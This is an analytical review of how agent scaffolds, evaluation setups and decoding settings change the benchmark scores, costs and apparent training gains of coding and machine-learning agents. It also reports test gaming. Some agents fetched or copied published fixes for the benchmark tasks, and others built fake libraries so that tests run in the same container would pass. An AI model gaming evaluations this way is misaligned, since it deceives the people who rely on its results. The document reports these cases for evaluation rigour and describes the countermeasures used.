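| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hardest | 3.2 and 4.0 (two runs) |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

The cost depends on how much text the scaffold sends at each step and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took about the same number of steps, so Claude Code cost nearly twice as much as mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and its context grew at each step, so it used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

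On SWE-Bench Pro V2, too, the scaffold's effect on token use depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. On the harder GAIA questions, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt and planner-then-executor made about 6. A correct answer on these questions cost from $0.23 for Gemini in planner-then-executor to $1.20 for Sonnet in Planner-Actor-Rater, although Starace warns that these estimates may not match the amounts billed.

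Using more tokens does not reliably raise the score. Vats and Golev cite a comparison from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold with 257 million input tokens and 57.8% in another with 3.9 million. Liu and Han cite a test of 35 consecutive releases of a single scaffold, in which token use nearly doubled but the score did not improve significantly.

Some published cost comparisons between scaffolds also change the model. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the effect of scaffolds with two agents that scored within two points of each other on web-browsing tasks but differed ninefold in cost, at $171 and $1,577. The cheaper agent used GPT-5 in SeeAct and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, so part of the cost difference comes from the models' prices and behavior.

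### Memory, time limits and faulty tasks

The evaluation setup can move a score as much as a new scaffold does. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic measured a 6-point difference between its strictest and most generous containers (p < 0.01), which exceeds most of the scaffold differences in Liu and Han's larger task set. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Agents have fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and the remaining errors are mostly model refusals and responses that exceed the output limit.

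The same time limit can affect scaffolds differently. On the server that Liu and Han used for the Qwen models, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other scaffolds. They therefore gave Claude Code a longer limit and checked afterwards that the longer limit did not explain OpenCode's deficit. Vats and Golev capped Goose and OpenHands at 40 turns but could not do the same for OpenCode, whose long attempts ran until the 15-minute time limit. The effect of a limit also depends on whether unfinished work is graded. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit, and 65 of them passed anyway because the checker graded the code as it stood.

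Faulty tasks affect agents' scores more than their ranking. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.96). A new scaffold tested after the repairs could therefore look up to 12 points better than it is when compared with a score from before them.

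### Agents that look up the answer

Tasks built from real GitHub issues have a published solution, and an agent with internet access can find it. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original fix in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. In 152 of these, the agent cited the number of the issue or code change it was supposed to reproduce. Claude models did this in 4 of 445 attempts. Of the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The two groups may have involved different tasks, so the 25-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much fetching the fix helped. Liu and Han discarded all these runs and blocked the network.

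Dan and colleagues saw a similar problem on the original SWE-bench Pro. A leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, although the model would have failed a few of them in any rerun.

Web access depends partly on the scaffold, because some scaffolds run web searches outside the container, and blocking the container's network doesn't stop them. Comparing a scaffold that has such a search tool with one that doesn't may measure access to the answers. Dan and colleagues switched off such search tools and allowed the container to contact only the model.

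When Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling could not download a software library that a task needed, they sometimes built a fake version of it in the container. The tests then passed because the checker ran in the same container and used the fake library. Dan and colleagues caught these cases by copying only the agent's code changes into a fresh container and rerunning the tests. They applied this second check to their main results but not to the comparison of scaffolds, where the checker graded each attempt in the container the agent had used.

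## How does the scaffold change the gain that training appears to bring?

The *training gain* is a trained model's score minus its base model's score. Developers usually report it for one scaffold, often the one that produced the training data. Changing the scaffold can change the two models' scores by different amounts, which changes the training gain. One coding model's training gain was 24.5 points in one scaffold and 6.4 in another.

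It takes four numbers to find out how much of a gain carries over: the scores of the base model and the trained model in the training scaffold, and the scores of both in another scaffold. Suppose a trained model scores 50% in its training scaffold and 35% elsewhere. It seems to have lost much of what training taught it. But if the base model drops from 30% to 15% in the same move, the gain is 20 points in both scaffolds, and the second scaffold is simply harder to work in. If the base model stays at 30%, the gain has shrunk from 20 points to 5. In general:

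```
change in the gain  =  change in the trained model's score
                       −  change in the base model's score
```

### Four trained models in four scaffolds

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four fine-tuned coding models with their base models on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Lego and the Nebius model learned from attempts recorded in OpenHands, the open-source scaffold behind most public training data for coding agents. SERA and Nex-N1 came from other pipelines, and Nex-N1's training data mixed several formats. The table gives each score in percent, with the gain over the base model in brackets:

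| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B (base)** | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (base)** | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
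| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego scores 15 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, but its gain from training is 6 points larger there, because the base model scores 21 points lower and solves only 8% of the tasks. As a share of the base model's failures, the gains are about the same: training removed 33% of them in OpenHands and 32% in mini-SWE-agent. On either measure, the 15-point drop is not a sign that the benefit of training was lost in mini-SWE-agent.

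The Nebius model did lose much of its training gain when the scaffold changed. Its score falls by 29.3 points between the same two scaffolds, while its base model's falls by 11.2, so its gain over the base model shrinks by 18.1 points.

Thangarajah and colleagues mostly discuss the scores themselves. SWE-Lego drops by 8.4 points from OpenHands to Claude Code, and they suggest that unfamiliar planning conventions could account for a substantial part of this. But the untrained base model also drops by 5.8 points, so only 2.6 points of the drop can be due to training. They also argue that the base models vary less between scaffolds than the trained ones. That is true in points, but the base model Qwen3-32B loses nearly three quarters of its successes between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the trained model SERA loses about half.

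Which training recipe looks best also depends on the scaffold. SWE-Lego, SERA and Nex-N1 all started from Qwen3-32B, so the one with the highest score in a scaffold also has the largest gain there. Nex-N1 leads in Claude Code by 6.6 points, SERA in OpenCode by 9.6 and SWE-Lego in mini-SWE-agent by 11.2. In OpenHands the three are within 4 points of each other.

Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the standard error is 2.1 points for a gain and 3.0 points for the difference between two gains. Two gains therefore have to differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The Nebius model's lost gain is well above this threshold, but SWE-Lego's extra 6 points in mini-SWE-agent only just reach it.

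Thangarajah and colleagues measured only one of the six OpenHands scores themselves, the 29.0% for Qwen3-32B, and quote the other five. This makes the OpenHands gains of SWE-Lego, SERA and Nex-N1 less reliable, because each gain compares scores from two evaluation setups. SERA's quoted score, for example, was measured with a context limit of 64,000 tokens, about twice the length used in its training. The scores in the other columns are better matched, but a four-number comparison for SWE-Lego or Nebius needs the OpenHands scores.

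### When the model and the scaffold cannot communicate

SWE-Lego's 10-point loss in OpenCode is not evidence that training made it worse at fixing bugs, because it writes tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser (the code that extracts the tool's name and arguments from a response) cannot read. In most attempts OpenCode found no usable action, so the agent could not change any files. All the successes must have come from the minority of attempts with readable calls, where the agent succeeded at least 16.8% of the time and perhaps much more often.

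SERA and Nex-N1 failed in Claude Code for another reason. Their training had limited them to 32,768 tokens of context, and Claude Code allows up to 32,000 tokens for a response, which leaves only 768 for instructions and code. Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context windows with a technique called YaRN and reported the resulting scores. If they had recorded SERA's failure as a score of zero, its change in Claude Code would have been −23.2 points instead of +10.2.

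Such failures can also lower the base model's score, which makes the gain look larger. This might explain Qwen3-32B's 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, since that scaffold has no structured tool calls and expects shell commands. *DCAS* does not report how many of the model's attempts contained a valid command, which would settle the question.

### All four numbers from one laboratory

Thangarajah and colleagues also trained a model of their own, which avoids the problem of quoted scores. They took 576 successful attempts by GLM-4.7 in Claude Code and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on them. Each attempt contained a plan followed by its execution. They then ran the base and trained models in three scaffolds:

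| | Claude Code (training scaffold) | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.8% | 46.0% | 35.4% |
| Trained model | 52.8% | 47.6% | 39.2% |
| Gain | +10.0 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

They conclude that the model learned a skill that transfers between scaffolds, rather than merely memorising one of them. But each gain has a standard error of 2.1 points, so neither gain outside Claude Code is clearly above zero. The table is stronger evidence that most of the gain did not transfer, since both outside gains are more than 6 points below the gain in Claude Code.

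The trained model scores higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode, although its base model scores higher in OpenCode. A lab that chose a scaffold by testing the base model would therefore have picked the lower-scoring one for the trained model.

### The same lessons in two scaffolds

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, varied the training scaffold and kept the rest of the training as similar as possible. A stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, worked on GitHub issues in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenHands. From each scaffold, they took about 12,000 successful attempts and fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on them. They then tested both copies in both scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified:

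| Training scaffold | Tested in mini-SWE-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |
| None (base model) | not reported | 22.0% |

The original comparison has no row for the base model, so the base model's score comes from another part of *Orchard*. Without that row, comparing scores across the table is risky, because the drop from 57.9% to 19.0% combines the effect of training with any difference in how hard the two scaffolds are for this model.

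Comparing the two trained models within a column avoids the problem. Both started from the same base model, so its score cancels when we subtract one model's gain from the other's. The model trained in a different scaffold from the one used in the test scores 29.9 points lower in mini-SWE-agent and 34.5 points lower in OpenHands. Both gaps are far larger than any noise from single runs.

In OpenHands, where the base score is known, the model trained there gained 31.5 points over the base, while the model trained in mini-SWE-agent lost 3.0. The loss could be chance, but training on 12,000 worked examples of successful bug fixing recorded in mini-SWE-agent brought no measurable benefit in OpenHands.

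Peng and colleagues suggest that training in OpenHands transfers slightly better than training in mini-SWE-agent, because 28.0% is higher than 19.0%. This depends on the base model's score in mini-SWE-agent, which is missing. If that score were 31%, the gain there would also be −3.0, and training would transfer equally well in both directions. Such a high score is unlikely, because a closely related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored only 14.0% in mini-SWE-agent in tests by Thangarajah and colleagues. The suggestion may well be right, but confirming it requires a run of the base model in mini-SWE-agent.

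Peng and colleagues also tested other groups' models outside their usual scaffolds. Scale-SWE, which has a published score of 64.0% in OpenHands, produced malformed tool calls in both mini-SWE-agent and Kimi-CLI, so it has no valid score in either. OpenSWE-32B, which has a published score of 62.4%, scored 54.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. One table in *Orchard* lists the 62.4% under OpenHands and another lists it under SWE-agent, so it is unclear which scaffold produced that score. Their own model, trained on attempts from both mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, scored 64.3% in mini-SWE-agent, 62.1% in OpenHands and 45.0% in Kimi-CLI, which was not used in its training.

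Peng and colleagues attribute both the malformed calls and the lower scores to the models not having learned skills independent of the scaffold. The evidence does not establish this, because an agent whose commands never run has had no chance to show whether it can fix the bug. They also give no base score in Kimi-CLI, so we cannot tell how much of their own model's 19-point drop is lost training gain and how much arises because Kimi-CLI is difficult for any model of this kind.

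### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning outside the training scaffold

Fine-tuning on recorded attempts also teaches a model habits that suit one scaffold. Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a single scaffold too. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model in several scaffolds. The task is to write a program that trains a machine-learning model on a competition's data, then submit the trained model's predictions.

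The fine-tuned models learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 60 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. The reinforcement-learned models practised on 848 small synthetic tasks in the ReAct scaffold. The first test was MLE-bench-lite, a set of 22 other Kaggle competitions. It counts how many of the agent's submissions would have earned a medal:

| Model and scaffold | Base | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement-learned |
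|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ReAct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIRA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ReAct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIRA | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The reinforcement-learned models won on average 2 more medals than their base models in ReAct and 1.5 more in the other scaffolds. The fine-tuned models averaged 1 more in ReAct and 0.5 fewer in the others. This fits the view that reinforcement learning transfers better across scaffolds, but each medal is 4.5 percentage points and no single row shows a reliable difference. Zhou and colleagues write that their reinforcement-learned models beat the base models in every combination of scaffold and benchmark, but the 30B model only ties its base model in AIDE.

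The second test, MLE-Dojo, has 62 competitions, and its differences are much larger. The score is roughly the percentage of human entries that the agent's submission would have beaten. The brackets show how often the agent produced a valid submission at all:

| Model and scaffold | Base | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement-learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MLE-Agent | 9.6 (27%) | 0.7 (3%) | 12.6 (40%) |
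| Qwen3-14B, AIDE | 37.7 (74%) | 27.5 (63%) | 37.9 (76%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MLE-Agent | 29.1 (71%) | 7.3 (18%) | 38.6 (84%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIDE | 26.0 (60%) | 28.1 (66%) | 28.7 (77%) |

In MLE-Agent, the fine-tuned 30B model made 11 valid submissions, against 44 for its base model, a fall far too large to be chance. In AIDE, on the same competitions, it did slightly better than its base model, so fine-tuning had not destroyed its ability to do the work. If an invalid submission counts as zero, its valid submissions in MLE-Agent averaged 41.5, against 41.0 for the base model's. Those 11 competitions may have been easier than average, but the model's problem in MLE-Agent appears to have been getting submissions accepted. The fine-tuned 14B model, by contrast, lost about as many points in AIDE as in MLE-Agent.

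Reinforcement learning raised the score in all four rows, though by only 0.1 points for the 14B model in AIDE. On the same assumption about invalid submissions, 5.3 points of the 30B model's 9.4-point gain in MLE-Agent came from more valid submissions and the rest from better ones. The reward directly encouraged valid submissions by giving up to 40% of the maximum for properly formatted reasoning and a valid output file.

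The experiment cannot show whether the training method made the difference, because the two groups of models also learned from different tasks, and 60 competitions are few for fine-tuning. MLE-Dojo also supplies only two of the four numbers, because Zhou and colleagues did not run it in ReAct.

### A gain that changes sign at temperature 0

Decoding settings can change a training gain as much as a scaffold can. In the ten-run averages from Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's score minus that of its base model, Qwen3-32B, gives four gains, in points:

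| | R2E-Gym (training scaffold) | nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended temperatures | +10.5 | +15.0 |
| Temperature 0 | −3.1 | +4.0 |

In R2E-Gym, the trained model scores 34.4% at the recommended temperatures, compared with 23.9% for its base model. At temperature 0, it scores 19.2%, below the base model's 22.3%. With ten runs each, these differences have standard errors of about 0.7 points, so the reversal is not noise. The drop in the trained model's score accounts for nearly all of the reversal, since it loses 15.2 points at temperature 0 while the base model loses 1.6.

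A paper that evaluated both models at temperature 0 "for reproducibility" could have reported that the training failed. Comparing the models at their recommended temperatures is closer to how people would use them, but those temperatures are different (1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.6 for Qwen3-32B), so part of the 10.5 points could come from temperature. Testing both models at several temperatures would show how much.

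For the machine-learning competitions, Zhou and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 during reinforcement learning but evaluated in ReAct at temperature 0. If their models respond as DeepSWE-preview did, the ReAct scores understate what the training achieved. They may not, since Devstral-2, another model trained for coding, scored almost the same at both settings.

The other surprise is that DeepSWE-preview's gain over its base model is larger in nano-agent than in its own training scaffold. DeepSWE-preview scores 3 points lower in nano-agent, but the base model scores 7.5 points lower. SWE-Lego shows the same pattern in mini-SWE-agent, but the evidence for DeepSWE-preview is much better because its two gains differ by 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.8.

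### Ability, familiarity and compatibility

A training gain can have three sources. The model may have become better at the task, so that it would fix more bugs with any reasonable set of tools. It may have learned one interface, including its command names, the format of its results and when to submit. Or training may have removed a compatibility failure, such as tool calls that the scaffold could not parse. Training can also introduce such a failure in a scaffold where the base model had none.

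Compatibility is the easiest to check. An evaluator can count the attempts without a single valid action for both the base and trained models, then repair the parser or context limit and rerun the test. Any points recovered this way had been lost to incompatibility rather than a lack of skill at the task. The repair for SERA and Nex-N1 in Claude Code was such a check. For SWE-Lego in OpenCode, the equivalent would be to add a small program that translates the model's tool calls into the expected format. Until someone runs that test, the −10.0 is almost no evidence about the model's ability.

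Familiarity with one interface cannot explain a gain in a scaffold that the model never saw in training. DeepSWE-preview's 15-point gain in nano-agent is therefore good evidence that it learned something more general than how to use R2E-Gym. But it may have learned basic agent habits, such as issuing valid commands and finishing with a submission, rather than skill at finding bugs. Base models often lack these habits, and a model can learn them in one scaffold and use them in another. The 30B model's extra valid submissions in MLE-Agent may be an example.

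The part of a gain that does not transfer to a new scaffold is harder to interpret. It may reflect familiarity with the training scaffold, or the trained model may have skills that it cannot use in the new one because of a compatibility failure. The matrix in *Orchard* shows that mismatched scaffolds lower scores by 30 to 35 points, but not how much of the drop comes from each cause. To separate them, Peng and colleagues would have to report how many of the mismatched attempts contained malformed tool calls.

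Testing in one outside scaffold is also not enough to show how much of a gain carries over. From Nex-N1's results in OpenHands and Claude Code alone, we would conclude that its gain carried over in full and even grew. Its results in mini-SWE-agent suggest that only about a third did. SERA's gains also vary, from 10.2 to 18.4 points outside OpenHands. A gain that appears in several unfamiliar scaffolds, with valid actions from both models in each, is the best evidence of ability that these comparisons can provide.

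### Published gains with a number missing

*Orchard* reports that its training lifted Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking by 45.5 points, from 22.0% in OpenHands to 67.5% in mini-SWE-agent. That difference combines the effect of training with the effect of changing the scaffold. Fine-tuning alone raised the OpenHands score to 62.1%, a gain of 40.1 points in the same scaffold. Reinforcement learning then added 3.2 points in mini-SWE-agent. The total gain in mini-SWE-agent can't be calculated without the base model's score there, and could be larger or smaller than 45.5 points.

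For a newer base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 61.4% to 69.7%. The two scores are comparable because both are averages of three runs in mini-SWE-agent. The headline score of 73.0% also includes the gain from having a second model pick the best of six attempts. All these scores come from the scaffold used for training, so the 8.3-point gain could reflect greater ability, familiarity with that scaffold, or both.

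Thangarajah and colleagues report a gain of 14.4 points for their trained model in a newer release of Claude Code. They never ran the base model in that release, so the gain is measured against its score in the older one. Their gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent also come from an unequal comparison, because the trained model wrote a plan before starting work and the base model did not. When both models write a plan, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points.

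Readers can make the same mistake by taking the two scores from different papers. *Orchard* lists a score of 51.6% in OpenHands for the base model in that experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. Compared with that score, the trained model's 52.8% in Claude Code would be a gain of 1.2 points instead of 10.0.

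## Why does training tie a model to its scaffold, and can this be avoided?

When a trained model scores lower in a new scaffold, the scaffold may offer less to any model, or this particular model may be using it badly. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separate the two with an exact identity:

```
J  =  C − M
```

J is the agent's *return* in a given scaffold, which is its average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour. C is the *ceiling*, the highest return any model could reach in that scaffold. M is the *mismatch*, the return this model loses because its choices differ from the best ones. Training within one scaffold can change only M, while switching scaffolds can change both. A new scaffold lowers an unchanged model's return whenever it raises the mismatch by more than it raises the ceiling.

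Mu and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Suppose the old scaffold pays 1 for pressing the left button and nothing for the right, while the new one pays nothing for the left and 2 for the right. With a moderate penalty, a model fully trained in the old scaffold presses left 88% of the time. If it keeps doing so in the new scaffold, its return collapses even though the ceiling has more than doubled:

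| | Return J | Ceiling C | Mismatch M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| New scaffold, same model | 0.07 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| New scaffold, fully retrained model | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 |

In longer tasks, the mismatch adds up over many decisions:

```
M  =  τ/(1 − γ)  ×  average over visited states of  KL(model's choices ‖ best choices)
```

The KL divergence measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the best ones at a given step, and is zero when they agree. τ is the strength of the penalty (0.5 in the button example), and γ is a discount that makes later steps count for less. The average covers the states the model itself reaches, so poor action probabilities count for more at a common step than at a rare one.

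A fully trained model's probabilities encode how much better one action is than another in its training scaffold, after accounting for the base model's preferences. In the button example, τ × log(0.88/0.12) is about 1, which is how much more reward the left button gave than the right. The model carries these learned preferences into its next scaffold, where they may be wrong.

### Reversing the order of the fields

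Mu and colleagues needed tasks small enough to solve completely so that they could calculate ceilings exactly. They used three kinds of web-page task from the MiniWoB++ benchmark, such as ticking the right checkboxes or clicking five numbers in ascending order. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, in six scaffolds. At each step the model picked one action from a full menu, and it could make at most ten decisions per task.

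In the basic scaffold, the model sees a set of fields that includes the instruction, the state of the page and the menu, where a one-letter code stands for each action. Mu and colleagues changed only the presentation and tested the model trained in this scaffold on 576 new tasks. They kept the rewards and the penalty the same, so the best choices and the ceiling of 0.438 did not change:

| Presentation | States where the model's top choice changed | Mismatch | Success |
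|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.015 | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 0.484 | 19.2% |
| Menu as a list | 9.2% | 0.023 | 86.0% |
| Codes shifted by one | 27.7% | 0.148 | 57.1% |
| Codes reversed | 30.0% | 0.130 | 68.2% |
| Codes shuffled | 25.3% | 0.110 | 67.6% |

Reversing the order of the fields lowered the model's score by 66 points, although each field kept its contents. This shows that a trained model can be very sensitive to field order, but we can't tell whether training caused the sensitivity without the untrained model's scores for both orders.

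Running all six trained copies in all six scaffolds gives better evidence that training ties a model to its scaffold. In each scaffold, the copy trained there had the preferences closest to the best ones.

### A scaffold that hurts at first

Another of the six scaffolds lets the model make two clicks in one decision. Mu and colleagues moved the model from the basic scaffold into this one, then gave one copy 1,024 more training updates there and another copy the same number in the basic scaffold. The success rates were:

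| Model | Basic scaffold | Double-click scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| After more training in the basic scaffold | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| After more training in the double-click scaffold | 78.3% | 88.2% |

Double clicks lowered the original model's success rate by 12 points, so a developer who tested only that model would have rejected them. But the best agent in the table was trained with double clicks, and it scored 4.8 points higher than the copy given equal extra training in the basic scaffold. Training with double clicks also tied the model to its new scaffold, since its success rate in the basic scaffold fell by almost 7 points.

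The identity shows when such a reversal happens. The adapted agent's gain in return over the original agent is:

```
gain  =  (new ceiling − old ceiling)  +  old mismatch  −  remaining mismatch
```

Double clicks raised the ceiling by only 0.012. The mismatch was 0.015 in the original scaffold and 0.137 in the new one before adaptation, so the switch caused a net loss of 0.110 (0.012 + 0.015 − 0.137). Adaptation reduced the mismatch to 0.019 and turned the loss into a gain of 0.008 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.014), but it took as many updates as the original training.

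Mu and colleagues considered all 30 moves from one of the six scaffolds to another. In 22 of them, testing the unchanged model would have led them to reject the new scaffold. In 13 of these, the new ceiling was no higher than the return the agent already had, so further training could not have helped. They trained the model further in the other nine cases, and it overtook the original agent in all seven where the ceiling had risen but not in the two where the ceiling had fallen. Seven of the 22 rejections would therefore have been wrong.

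Those seven gains are measured by return, and in one case the success rate fell by half a point. Only the two moves from the basic scaffold were compared with the same amount of extra training in the old scaffold. Return barely rose in that control, which suggests that extra training alone does not explain the other gains, but the control covers only one of the six starting points.

The ceiling also depends on how the base model behaves, not only on the scaffold. Three of the seven successful moves led to a scaffold that allows the same clicks as the basic one and only adds instructions. Its ceiling is 0.081 higher because the instructions change the base model's behaviour, and the return penalises departures from that behaviour.

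### From checkboxes to coding

Nobody can calculate the best policy for a coding agent, so Mu and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, as a stand-in. They ran an unchanged Qwen3.5-9B in five coding scaffolds on the 39 tasks of Terminal-Bench Lite. The model's average score ranged from 47.9% in DeepAgents to 64.1% in Terminus-2. On three of the tasks, they compared the two models' choices, sorted into 13 categories such as inspecting files or running commands. Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the estimated ceiling ranked the scaffolds in the same order as their scores, but neither estimate did so alone.

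A random ordering of five scaffolds would match one time in 120. But the estimates for the top two scaffolds are 0.297 and 0.296, and their scores differ by less than the noise in three runs, so getting that pair right was partly luck. The sizes of the estimates are also unreliable. In this set-up, the exact difference between ceiling and mismatch equals the success probability, which cannot be negative, yet the estimate for DeepAgents is −0.168. The experiment involved no training, so it supports the split into two terms but does not show that training ties coding agents to a scaffold.

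### Habits a model can learn from one scaffold

The identity gives the cost of a mismatch without saying which habits cause it. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, lists three ways in which a model can overfit to a single scaffold:

- **Format:** the model gets used to one way of writing tool calls, and more of its calls fail to parse when the format changes.
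- **Context structure:** the model depends on the order in which the scaffold arranges the history, and does worse when that order changes.
- **Control flow:** the model relies on the scaffold to prompt it to reflect or stop, and fails to plan for itself in a scaffold that does not.

The list includes no measurements, but SWE-Lego's unreadable tool calls in OpenCode are a clear example of a format problem. The reversed fields show how much the arrangement of the context can matter.

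Thangarajah and colleagues argue that all the scaffolds they studied share the same basic loop, so a model that does badly in a new one must be unfamiliar with its conventions. They consider planning, which is part of control flow, the convention most likely to be responsible. They use *explicit planning* to mean writing a plan before changing any code, and *implicit planning* to mean how the agent divides up the work, orders its tool calls, decides when to stop exploring and recovers from failures.

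To test how much planning matters, they gave Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct plans from different sources in Claude Code and measured its score on SWE-bench Verified:

| Source of the plan | Score |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% and 56.0% (two settings) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Sonnet's plans added 15 points, more than the 8.4 points that SWE-Lego lost when it moved from OpenHands to Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues infer that a planning deficit could plausibly explain much of such a loss. But a better plan can raise a score even if poor planning did not cause the loss. The planner could also explore the codebase for up to 500 turns, so a stronger model's plan may already identify the faulty code and how to fix it.

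Their data allow a more direct test. If a missing plan caused the drop between scaffolds, adding one should narrow the gap. Nex-N1 scored 24.6 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code without a plan, and 24.8 points lower when it wrote one first. For the Nebius model, adding a plan changed the gap from 10.2 to 10.4 points. Explicit planning therefore explains none of the difference between these two scaffolds.

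The evidence on implicit planning comes from fine-tuning. Besides the model they trained on full attempts in Claude Code, Thangarajah and colleagues trained another copy on only the planning phases of the same attempts:

| Training data | Tested without a plan | Tested with its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% |

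They conclude that both copies learned implicit planning, but only the one trained on full attempts learned to use a written plan. The 11-point gain from planning data alone is well above the noise, but the contrast between the copies is not. Writing a plan raised the score of the copy trained on full attempts by 3.0 points and lowered the other's by 0.6. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, this 3.6-point difference has a standard error of 3 points.

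The 11-point gain also does not show that the model learned planning in particular. Each planning phase supplied about 25 training examples, one per turn, so the model probably also practised searching and reading code with Claude Code's tools. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate planning from tool formats, turn management and context handling, which vary with it. The checkbox experiment shows that a change of layout alone can make a trained model fail on tasks that need very little planning.

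### Training in many scaffolds

If training in one scaffold creates these habits, training in many might prevent them. Bai, Song and colleagues tested this in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They divided a scaffold into five components: the system prompt, the tool interface, the form of tool outputs, context management and workflow. They wrote three versions of each, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. One version of the tool interface, for example, gives the tools meaningless names and adds fake tools. They chose 18 scaffolds for training so that each version of a component appears with each version of every other component in exactly two of them.

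Reinforcement learning then used about 13,500 office-style tasks, each in two similar scaffolds. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct trained with GRPO, the success rates on new tasks were:

| Training | Basic scaffold | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the basic scaffold only | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| In 18 scaffolds | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

Training in 18 scaffolds barely lowered the score in the basic scaffold and raised it by 10.5 points in the unseen combinations. The untrained model scored 34.8% in those combinations and 37.6% in Claude Code. Relative to these baselines, the added variety increased the gain from training from 13.3 to 23.8 points in the unseen combinations and from 8.5 to 12.1 points in Claude Code. Claude Code is the harder test, because the "unseen" scaffolds only recombine component versions used in training.

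Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with two model sizes, two training algorithms and three benchmarks. In Claude Code, training in 18 scaffolds gave higher scores in all 12 combinations, by 0.1 to 10.5 points. It also gave better results than reinforcement learning in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with a complex scaffold. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the larger model scored 41.2% in Claude Code after training in the 18 scaffolds and 36.3% after training in OpenClaw.

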